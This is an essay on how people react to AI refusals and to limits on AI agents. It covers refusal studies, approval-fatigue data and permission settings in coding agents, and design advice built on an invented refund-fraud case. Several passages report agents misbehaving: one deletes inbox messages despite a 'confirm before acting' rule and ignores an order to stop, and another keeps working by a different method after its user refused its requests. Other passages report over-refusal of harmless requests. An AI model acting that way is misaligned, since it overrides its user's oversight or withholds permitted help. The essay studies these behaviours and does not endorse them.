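Chat logs offer some evidence that wording matters. With a GPT-4 model from November 2023, Kireyev found that short refusals reduced further conversation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. In Chatbot Arena, longer ethical refusals also won more often than shorter ones. But neither researcher assigned the length at random, and a model may write more when it has a better reason to refuse. Zheng and colleagues did assign the style, so their ratings are stronger evidence that people prefer a polite, informative refusal to a flat one. Even so, their participants rated their satisfaction with an explained refusal at only 2.84 out of 7.

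### Would people take it better from a person?

People might resent a machine's refusal because they feel a machine has no business judging them, or mind it less because it isn't personal. The closest evidence comes from research on how companies treat customers. *Thumbs Up or Down*, by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, reports ten studies of how people react when a person or an algorithm accepts or rejects them, for example on an application. People were happier about an acceptance when it came from a person. The difference was smaller for rejections, and Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that people were equally unhappy whether a person or an algorithm rejected them.

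Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found in *Bad News?* that people resist unfavourable treatment less when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. This result may depend on the kind of bad news. The study covered offers that were better or worse than the customer expected. When the price is too high, a customer may suspect a human seller of greed but find it harder to suspect a machine. Someone whose application fails has less reason to suspect greed, whether a person or an AI made the decision.

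Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found direct evidence that suspicion matters. They asked 299 people about a bank that had put either an AI or one of its executives in charge of following ethical rules. Participants rated the bank 5.24 out of 7 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. They also more strongly suspected the executive of having ulterior motives (4.36 versus 3.02 for the AI). But the researchers had told everyone that the bank paid its executives according to profits, which gave the executive an obvious reason to bend the rules that the AI didn't have.

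In that experiment, the rules restrained the bank, and participants judged the rules from a customer's point of view. A bank employee whose deal the AI blocked might feel differently. Users may also suspect that an assistant refuses to discuss a drug dose because its developer fears a lawsuit. If they do, an AI's reputation for impartiality won't do much to make them accept the refusal.

None of these experiments tested how people react when someone working for them refuses. An algorithm that rejects a loan application acts for the bank, not the applicant. The human delegates who refused to cheat on die rolls would be a better comparison, but the people they worked for never learned of the refusals. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a method that researchers could adapt. A supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it, and the robot obeys, refuses on safety grounds,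 or refuses and proposes an alternative. People rate each response on measures such as appropriateness and trust. Adding a human warehouse worker who gives the same three responses would show whether people take a refusal differently from a machine.

### Wanting safeguards and minding refusals

Pasch cites a 2021 survey by Kieslich, Keller and Starke as evidence that users generally support safeguards against harmful or inappropriate content. Parents and teenagers also told Common Sense Media that AI needs safeguards. People could support safeguards and still penalise refusals for several reasons.

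People can support a safeguard that limits how others use AI and still be annoyed when it blocks their own request. Suppose an assistant has a million users, a thousand of whom would use it to write scam messages, and a rule against writing such messages also blocks one harmless request a year from each user (invented figures). A woman who worries about scams might think the rule is worthwhile. When the assistant refuses to write a sample scam message for training her staff, she is annoyed, but she would still vote for the rule. She lost half an hour to the refusal, but the rule may have spared her a dozen scam messages without her knowing.

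The people who support safeguards and the people who complain about refusals may also be different groups. Surveys include people who never receive ethical refusals, since only certain requests lead to them, and they made up less than 3% of the replies in Pasch's data. Most people could therefore support a safeguard even if most of those it stops object to it.

Surveys also bring to mind different cases from the refusals people meet in practice. A person who supports safeguards against "harmful content" is probably thinking of bombs and child abuse, not of cheating in a video game. If 70% of ethical refusals concern requests that a screening program classifies as harmless, she can support the rule she had in mind and still object to nearly every refusal she meets. Her objection would then be to the rule's inaccurate application, much like that of drivers who switched off speed warnings that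 misread the signs.

These explanations would have different consequences for a developer. Making refusals more accurate would satisfy a user who objects only to mistaken ones, but not a user who wants the rule to apply to everybody except himself. The second attitude resembles the one people had towards self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers. To find out how common it is, researchers could ask people which requests an assistant should refuse, then have it refuse those requests when the same people make them. Zheng and colleagues came close to this when they asked participants, at the end of their experiment, which of four kinds of request chatbots should refuse. The answers varied by kind, but the questions participants had put to the chatbots were too innocent to be clear examples of any of the four kinds.

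People can also dislike a refusal without rejecting the assistant. Nahar's participants rated refusals very low, but the five groups didn't differ significantly in their overall ratings of the assistant on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. Two or four refusals in 18 replies were not enough to lower their general opinion of it. Those refusals implied no criticism of the user, though, and an assistant that objected to 4 requests in 18 on moral grounds might receive lower overall ratings.

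### Is asking a question delegation?

Someone who asks an assistant how to recover deleted messages still has to recover them herself, so a refusal restricts her own action at least as much as a delegate's. Asking an assistant to write a speech is closer to delegation, because the assistant does the work. Chat logs and Chatbot Arena contain both kinds of request, but neither Kireyev nor Pasch reports whether people mind refusals more for one kind than the other.

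Low ratings for refusals also don't show that people accept limits on AI agents less readily than limits on themselves, since they might rate the same rule even lower if it bound them directly.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a man who asks his household robot for a beer and is refused because he is an alcoholic. The refusal limits what the robot will do for him, whereas a lock on his fridge would limit what he can do himself. Which he resents more may depend on whether he values the freedom to give his robot orders more than the freedom to help himself.

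Researchers could make a similar comparison with Zheng's questions. Half the participants would ask an assistant, and the other half would look up the answer in a database. Some people in each half would find the answer missing and read the same explanation of why. If the missing answer lowered satisfaction equally in both halves, people would be objecting to the rule rather than to an assistant disobeying them.

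## Do people keep the limits on AI agents that act for them?

People often loosen the limits that protect them from an agent's mistakes, mainly by no longer checking each action. New users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users may be tired of approval requests or may have come to trust the agent, and the data do little to distinguish these explanations. There is much less evidence about limits that protect other people from the user, such as a rule against forging documents, because users usually can't switch those off.

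### Four limits on one trip

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a trip to Lisbon. She sets a spending cap of $900, so the agent can't pay for a flight and hotel that together cost $940. She lets it search for hotels and read her calendar, but not open her bank statements. Before it buys the flight, it shows her the price and waits for her approval. A week later she changes her mind and tells the agent to forge a doctor's note so the airline will refund her non-refundable ticket. The agent declines because its maker prohibits forgery regardless of the user's settings.

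| Limit | Who usually sets it | Whom it mainly protects | How a user can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The user | The user | Raise the cap |
| Allowed actions | The user or her employer | The user or her employer | Allow more actions |
| Approval request | The maker at first, then the user | The user | Approve a whole class of actions, or turn requests off |
| Fixed prohibition | The maker | Mostly other people | Use another agent, or do the task herself |

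AI companies differ over which rules can be overridden. Ao and Wu note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both have some rules that no user can override. Google lets developers adjust its filters for categories such as hate speech but always blocks certain core harms, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control.

A limit also needs software that enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

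Unlike the other three limits, approval requests don't forbid any action. They take up the user's time with interruptions, so someone who turns them off may still want a careful agent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant requests tended to be an automated check, which users could not always control.

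For the same reason, data on approval requests aren't enough to measure an acceptance gap. The nearest equivalent for a person working alone is the "Are you sure?" prompt that appears before she deletes a file. A researcher would also need to know how many people turn that prompt off.

### The rules people write

Yan tested how people outside the software industry use these limits. In an online simulation, 113 Americans supervised an agent through a day of email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or refuse all 18. For the second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and asked the user about the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing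 information, deleting something and reading private information.

Members of the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, they usually said yes, even to things they had not requested. The table compares this group with the one that had to decide on everything.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people who decided on everything | Approved by people whose rule was "ask" |
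|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Selection explains some of the difference, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so received no request. But even counting the actions those rules blocked, the group that wrote rules stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

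An approval was not necessarily a mistake, since a woman who never asked for a lounge pass may still be glad of the offer, especially when the $25 is not real money. But the experiment does show that these people rarely used their rules to forbid anything. They kept the right to decide, much as principals did in the experiments on decision rights, and then let the agent go ahead.

Programmers say they have firmer limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full control of the computer. But only 22% refused blanket permission and preferred that the agent ask every time.

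Such answers may describe what people intend better than what they usually do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. In it, 21% said they often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request, and 64% said they often approved at least one of the survey's seven kinds of action this way.

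### What changes with experience

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned off all approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

The increase may not come from the same people changing their minds. Anthropic counted only users who had signed up since 19 September 2025 and published the figures in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. Tracking each person's settings from their first session would show how much of the increase comes from experience.

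Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns (continuous stretches of work), while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Users can loosen the limits on an agent by permanently approving a whole class of actions, turning off all permission requests, or letting a second AI model decide which actions need attention. They can also confine the agent to a sealed-off workspace, where its mistakes can do little damage, and stop checking what it does there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such confinement as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. A user who turns off requests inside such a workspace has replaced permission requests with confinement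 as the limit on the agent, and 82% of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they were more willing to grant permission there.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again before running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

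That August, Anthropic made the second AI model the default for most individual users and small teams. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, usually without asking anyone. Employers can also choose the setting, as the medical company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. From then on, the number of users in each mode reflects inertia and company policy as well as what users want.

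Loosening the limits may often be reasonable, because most of what agents do can be undone. Of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8%, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude classified these actions and could not detect any checks outside the data.

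### Tired, trusting or opposed

A user may turn off approval requests because she is tired of them, because she trusts the agent and watches it in another way, or because she doesn't want the limit. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The approval rate alone would show little, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Users evidently wanted a say in what the agent would do, and they read what it wrote when the decision seemed worth their time.

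Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous approval requests by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic changed the text of an approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

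The decline looks like fatigue, but even fresh testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared because neither the code nor the computer was theirs. Anthropic published the result to justify a feature of its own product, although independent surveys had similar results. In Salerno's survey, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were all so similar.

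That remark could describe trust just as well as fatigue. Fifty harmless requests in a row are tiring, but they also give people reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. People would check less over time in either case, so neither the testers' decline nor the survey answers can distinguish the two. Comparing how much people check before and after a night's rest would help, because rest should reduce fatigue but not trust.

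Some of the trust seems to be justified by the agents' performance. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. About a third of Salerno's respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable.

The evidence is weaker that people who stop approving actions make up for it by watching in another way. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9%, but this may be partly because users who have turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting the agent, while those who approve each step can usually refuse a request instead. The published averages also don't show whether the people who interrupt are the same people who turned approval off.

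People seem to watch mainly for whether an agent is doing the job properly. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

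Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers compensate for giving their agents more freedom, and found none. Developers who gave more freedom tended to look less closely at requests, and were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could reach. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't replace checking those actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in it. These findings rest on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and a survey of 203 people can miss weak relationships, but they make it harder to believe that developers compensate with other precautions.

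Developers who knew about the risks of agents were less strict with them. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had been using them.

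Few of these users seem to oppose limits outright. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that work within set bounds, show what they are doing or can undo it. People who objected to limits as such would probably not ask for more of them.

The automated check is a better test because it keeps a limit while removing most of the requests for approval. Users who were only tired of the requests should be content with it, while those who dislike the limit itself should turn the check off too. The software company Gusto adopted the check because its engineers were drifting towards skipping approval entirely. About 10% of sessions there included a blocked action, and the engineers apparently tolerated this, though their employer had chosen the system. The agent usually finds another way to finish the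 task when the check blocks something, so the user may lose very little.

Not everyone is happy with an agent that finds another way after being refused permission. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued by a different method, and he could not tell whether it respected the limits he had set. He had wanted to rule out the whole approach, but he had only told the agent no to individual steps.

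### Limits that protect other people

Nearly all these data concern agents' errors. The user had not requested any of Yan's seven extra actions. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison leaves out harm that users did request, and those are the cases where a limit that protects other people would frustrate the user.

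Even without such a limit, some people are more careful when others are affected. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer called Kai, who uses the automated check for everything he writes but goes back to reviewing each step when the agent comments on other teams' work. Kai is one satisfied customer in a promotional article, and the surveys are less reassuring. Wu's sample included 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, they gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

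One feature of Claude Code allows a rough comparison between the limits users accept for themselves and those they accept for their agent. Its automated check never approves certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside address. Users who want to do this anyway can switch to a mode without the check or run the command themselves. Those who run it themselves and leave the check on accept a limit on their agent that they don't accept for themselves, while those who switch modes reject the limit for the agent too. Counting how often users do each would be better evidence about the acceptance gap than counting approved requests.

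Legal scholars want agents to have much broader limits of this kind. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should obey the law, because agents willing to break it could threaten people's lives and liberty. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* distinguishes between refusing an illegal order and refusing to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. The woman travelling to Lisbon might feel very differently about the two. If she asks only for a cheap room, she will probably be glad that her agent doesn't use a stolen discount code, which could get her into trouble. But the agent would defeat her purpose by refusing to forge a doctor's note she had asked for.

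Surveys show support for limits on AI, but mostly for AI that serves somebody else. In February 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for ITIF, a technology think tank. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports majority support for letting companies set these limits. The customer in that dispute was the government, so respondents could support limits without giving anything up. They might answer differently about limits on an agent that files their own taxes.

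The kind of limit may matter as well. In an experiment with 302 people, Nyilasy and colleagues found that an AI seemed more acceptable when it enforced moral rules than when it made moral decisions. The difference was modest. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the rule-enforcing AI would give the better rating about 60% of the time. Users might therefore take a refusal better if the agent cites a known law than if it appears to make its own judgment. But these participants were observers, and the AI did not refuse anything they wanted.

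It is also hard to tell what people mean when they say they want an obedient AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) groups people's wishes by the values behind them, and its definition of obedience includes both following rules and doing as told. These amount to the same thing for most errands but conflict when the user orders something illegal, so a survey has to specify the order. It also has to ask each person about both her own agent and other people's. Otherwise it can't show whether she holds the double standard that people had about self-sacrificing cars, which they wanted others to buy but didn't want to buy themselves.

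### Choosing a less restricted agent

Few studies have offered people two agents that differ only in their limits. The three AI helpers in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues differed in how much they did, not in what they refused to do. Claude Code's users have a cleaner choice because they can turn off approval without changing product or price, and many do. But they are choosing how much to guard against errors, not whether the agent may cheat for them.

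An agent that can't cheat may be worth having because other people will trust it. Ao and Wu analyse this with a mathematical model. Each person chooses between an agent that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat, and the other side sees this choice before deciding what to do.

Suppose two strangers swap flats for a week, and each can either look after the other's flat or neglect it (the figures are invented). Each gets 3 points if both take care and 1 point if neither does. If only one takes care, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Selfish people care only about points. Others, whom Ao and Wu call conditional cooperators, also get satisfaction worth 3 points when both take care. Mutual care is then worth 6 to them, so they prefer it to the 5 they would get by neglecting the flat of someone who looks after theirs.

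Without agents, a conditional cooperator who expects the other person to cooperate with probability *p* values cooperating at 6*p* and cheating at 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating only if *p* is 0.5 or more. If just 30% of people are conditional cooperators, they all expect others to cheat, so they cheat too, and everyone gets 1 point.

If a conditional cooperator picks an agent that can't cheat, another conditional cooperator who meets her sees that she is bound to take care, so he does too. Her expected value is then 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so choosing the more restricted agent is in her own interest.

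Counting only points, however, she averages 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, while every selfish person who meets her gets 5. Ao and Wu assume that preferences that earn more points become more common over time. Selfishness therefore spreads until so few conditional cooperators remain that nobody finds the restricted agent worth choosing.

That is a prediction about how a population changes, and it contains no data on what users choose now. It also assumes that people must deal with whomever they meet. When Ao and Wu let people refuse, one possible outcome is that everybody chooses the restricted agent and avoids anyone who doesn't. Even a traveller who would wreck a stranger's flat would then want an agent that can't cheat, because otherwise nobody would swap flats with him.

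## How should an agent that limits its own user be designed?

An agent should let its user change the limits that protect her, but not the few that protect other people from her. OpenAI and Anthropic make roughly this distinction in their published rules. The agent should tell her early and plainly what it won't do, then help her get what she wants another way. Most of the evidence on the finer design choices comes from drivers, forecasters and chatbot users, so a developer has to judge how well it applies to agents.

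In an invented case, Nadia's $180 coffee machine broke on 9 March, after its one-year guarantee ended on 1 March. She tells her agent this, then asks it to claim a refund from the shop and say the machine broke on 24 February. The agent's maker doesn't allow it to state something it knows is false in order to get money. The rule protects the shop and may cost Nadia $180, though she can still write the false claim herself.

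### Before the task or halfway through

The agent could tell Nadia about the rule when she first asks for help with a refund, or wait until she asks it to give the false date. Reactance theory suggests telling her early, before she starts to think she can order the agent to lie, but this is an inference from psychology rather than a finding about agents.

Publishing the rule isn't enough. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, promises users transparency about the important rules, mainly through the document itself, but Nadia won't read it before claiming for a coffee machine.

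But an early warning about fraud would insult most people with a broken coffee machine, who have no plan to lie. It would also teach the others what to hide. Nadia, for example, could tell the agent from the start that the machine broke on 24 February, and the agent would believe her.

That would weaken the rule but not entirely defeat it, because Nadia would have to tell the lie herself. Few people lied themselves in the die-roll experiments, though the share might be much higher for $180 than for a few cents. Still, the agent can get most of the benefit without mentioning fraud. It could ask, "When did it stop working? I'll give the shop the date you tell me."

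### When the user only hints

Nadia might write, "Get me the refund, and make sure the date isn't a problem," without ever asking for a false date. She could mean that the agent should pick a convenient date, or only that it should attach the receipt.

More capable agents are better at taking hints, which makes it harder to design one that limits its user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the spec's October 2026 revision, said that models must go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. Users want this for most errands. But if an agent works out what Nadia is hinting at and quietly acts on it, she can deny having asked. That kind of deniability is what made cheating so common when people set a machine's goal with a dial.

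The agent should therefore ask her for the date and never supply a fact she hasn't given it. Asking also protects an innocent user from an agent that reads too much into her words. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, likewise says requests should be "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally" (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

The evidence for this comes from the die-roll experiments, which are fairly close to the case of an AI agent. They also suggest that the question won't stop everyone, because some participants wrote dishonest rules even when they had to be explicit. No machine questioned those participants, so the experiments can't show how much the question would annoy people.

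### Advice or blocking

An advisory agent would warn Nadia that a false date could count as fraud, then send it if she insisted, while a blocking agent wouldn't send it. Judging by the research on speed limiters, users would find the warning more acceptable, but it would stop fewer lies. Claude Code's users approve nearly everything it asks them about, so a warning would be unlikely to stop someone who has already decided to lie.

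For decisions that mainly affect the user, both companies favour advice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's comparison of the old and new versions, sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a foolish choice but letting them make it. If a user wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she would decide on reflection as her decision. In a similar example from Askell and colleagues, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can say so, but should then try to fix it the programmer's way.

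The agent should block the false date instead of advising against it because the shop would bear the loss from Nadia's lie, whereas the programmer bears the consequences of the bad fix.

The agent can still block very little. It can find the receipt, look up the terms of the guarantee and draft an honest letter. If Nadia then writes to the shop herself, the limit has applied only to the agent. The agent shouldn't fill in the whole dishonest claim and leave only the date for her, because it would then have done nearly all the work of the fraud. Mowshowitz describes a related note in OpenAI's revised Spec that the model should not get round a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

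### Where the threshold lies

If Nadia says only that the machine broke "around the end of February, I think", the agent has to decide how suspicious it must be before it declines. Drivers' acceptance of speed limiters depended more on the margin over the limit than on how the system acted, but an honesty rule can't offer the same kind of margin, because a date that is wrong by only eight days can be all the fraud requires. The maker can instead adjust how much evidence the agent needs before it declines.

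In the invented figures below, 1,000 people claim for products that broke near the end of the guarantee, and 50 of them give a false date.

| | Suspicious agent | Trusting agent |
|---|---|---|
| False claims declined (of 50) | 45 | 30 |
| Honest claims declined (of 950) | 95 | 10 |
| Share of refusals that hit honest users | 68% | 25% |

The suspicious agent catches 15 more false claims but turns away 85 more honest people. That is a bad trade-off for a coffee machine, especially since the shop can also check the claim. The agent should decline only when it knows the date is false, for example because Nadia has just told it the real one. If missing a false claim could kill someone, a maker might reasonably prefer the suspicious agent.

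*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes safeguards that passed questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic had set them cautiously so that it could release Fable 5 quickly, and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce those mistakes, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone do harm.

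This is direct evidence from AI that a maker can start with strict limits and loosen them later. It is weaker evidence about what users accept, because the company's decision doesn't show how many users minded the strict limits.

### Another way to get the money

Nadia wants to lie only as a way to get $180 or a working coffee machine, and there may be lawful ways to get either. Some credit cards extend the maker's guarantee. In the European Union, a seller is liable for at least two years for faults that were present when it delivered the product. The agent could also tell the shop truthfully that the machine failed eight days after the guarantee ran out, and ask for a free repair as a favour.

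If one of these alternatives works, the limit takes a little of her time, whereas she loses $180 if the agent just declines. The evidence on offering alternatives is mixed, and it comes from chatbots that suggested a different subject to talk about. An agent can offer another route to the same goal, which people would probably value more, though this is an inference.

The agent should propose the alternative and wait for the user's answer. If, for example, it turned Nadia's refund claim into a complaint to her bank without asking, she might feel as the programmer did when his agent worked around his refusals.

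### What the agent explains

Evidence from AI assistants shows that people prefer refusals with reasons to refusals without them. The reason can be short, and it doesn't need to cover the ethics of fraud. The agent could say, "I can't give the shop a date that I know is wrong. Your card may cover this, so shall I check?" Nadia then knows that the agent is following a rule and hasn't run into a technical fault, and that rewording her request won't help.

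Users rated partial help that conceals what it leaves out above an open refusal, but Anthropic's rules forbid such concealment. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it must be open about not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It must not deliberately do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best.

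Openness may therefore lower users' ratings, but it matters more in an agent than in a chatbot. A person can see when a chatbot's answer is vague, but may not see what an agent has sent for them. Suppose Nadia's agent replaced her false date with "recently" and sent the claim without telling her. She would think it had done what she asked, and wait two weeks for a refund that the shop would not pay.

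Anthropic permits an agent to withhold its reasons for refusing a request. This makes sense for a request about weapons, where the reason might itself be a clue. But if an agent won't lie about dates to get a refund, it should tell the user so, because nobody can misuse that information.

### Whether there is an override

Forecasting studies suggest that people like to be able to change what a machine does. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes three studies that paid people for accurate forecasts. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. Such algorithms usually forecast better than people do, but people often abandon one after learning that it makes mistakes. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast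 better as a result.

The effect held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that a student will score 60, and the forecaster may move the prediction by at most 2 points, so she can't do much to correct a bad forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but cared much less about how much they had.

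The later pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, though a different test, supports the same conclusion. But distrust of algorithms isn't universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people rely on them widely, as with Netflix's recommendations and Kayak's travel searches. An override may win over fewer users where people already trust the algorithm.

The agent might refuse to change the date and still satisfy Nadia by letting her choose the letter's tone, when to send it, and whether to ask for money or a repair. But the forecasters could adjust the number that their pay depended on, while Nadia could not change the date, and she might not accept control over the tone instead.

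Nor did their changes hurt anyone else. That matters because an override works well only if the person who uses it also bears the cost. Let *b* be what the user gains by lifting a limit, *c* what it costs her, and *h* the harm to other people. A selfish user lifts the limit when

*b* > *c*,

but counting everyone's interests equally, she should lift it only when

*b* > *c* + *h*.

If *h* is zero, the two conditions are the same, and Nadia can be trusted with the switch. Suppose she has told the agent to spend no more than $10 on returning the machine, and a $15 courier would save her a week, which she values at $8. Lifting the cap costs her $5 more and saves her time worth $8, so she lifts it, and nobody else is worse off.

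If the user could switch off the agent's honesty rule, she would do it to give the shop a false date, because the lie gains her $180 and she counts the risk of getting caught as a $20 cost. But the shop loses $180, so the lie costs the two of them $200 in total to gain her $180. People who want to tell the truth have no use for such a switch, so almost everyone who used it would be someone the rule exists to stop.

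Limits that protect others need a way to correct mistakes. If Nadia had mistyped, and the machine really broke on 24 February, she should be able to say so and attach the repairer's note. The agent then applies the same rule to the corrected date. A user determined to lie can abuse this too, but she has to invent the evidence herself.

The cost argument also depends on the user thinking clearly. Fraudsters often talk their victims through a payment step by step, and could talk them through turning off the limit too. For a large payment that the bank can't reverse, a maker could keep the override but add a delay, as some of the phone-use caps did.

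### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI sorts its rules by who may change them. The levels below come from the 2025 version, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy essentially unchanged in October 2026.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the Spec | Don't help to break the law |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or group of users | Stricter rules for younger users |
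| Developer | The company that builds an app on the model | An app that handles only refunds |
| User | The user, by saying so | Keep a task's side effects small |
| Guideline | The user, even by implication | Don't swear, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. In October it moved the rule about side effects from root level to user level, a change that Mowshowitz regrets. At the same time, it put more emphasis on illegality and the exposure of private information when explaining what root rules are for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. Nadia could therefore probably change nearly everything about how the agent handles her claim except the lie.

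OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users write "Custom Rules" about what the agents may do on their own. A separate check runs before the agents act.

Anthropic relies less on levels and more on judgement. Askell and colleagues list a few things Claude must never do, but otherwise prefer good values to strict rules. They write that rules are predictable and harder to talk a model out of, but can't anticipate every case. They separate Claude's *principals*, whose instructions it should follow, from third parties, whose interests it should consider. Nadia is a principal and the shop is a third party. They say people have a right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". For Nadia, that covers whether to claim at all, but hardly what the shop believes about its guarantee.

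In the refund task, a maker could sensibly use a fixed rule against known falsehoods and leave doubtful cases to the model's judgement. The agent can state a fixed rule in one sentence before the work starts, which is hard to do with judgement. But judgement is better at telling whether a user who says "around the end of February" is hiding the date or has forgotten it.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude won't always live up to the constitution. So Nadia's agent might still lie for her, or refuse to send an honest claim.

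### Limits that depend on who is asking

A maker can also give different users different limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one model in two versions. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

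This arrangement eases the threshold problem. If a stranger asks how to break into a hospital's network, the agent can't tell whether he is an attacker or the hospital's security tester, so any single threshold will either help the attacker or block the tester. Checking who he is lets the maker be stricter with attackers than with testers.

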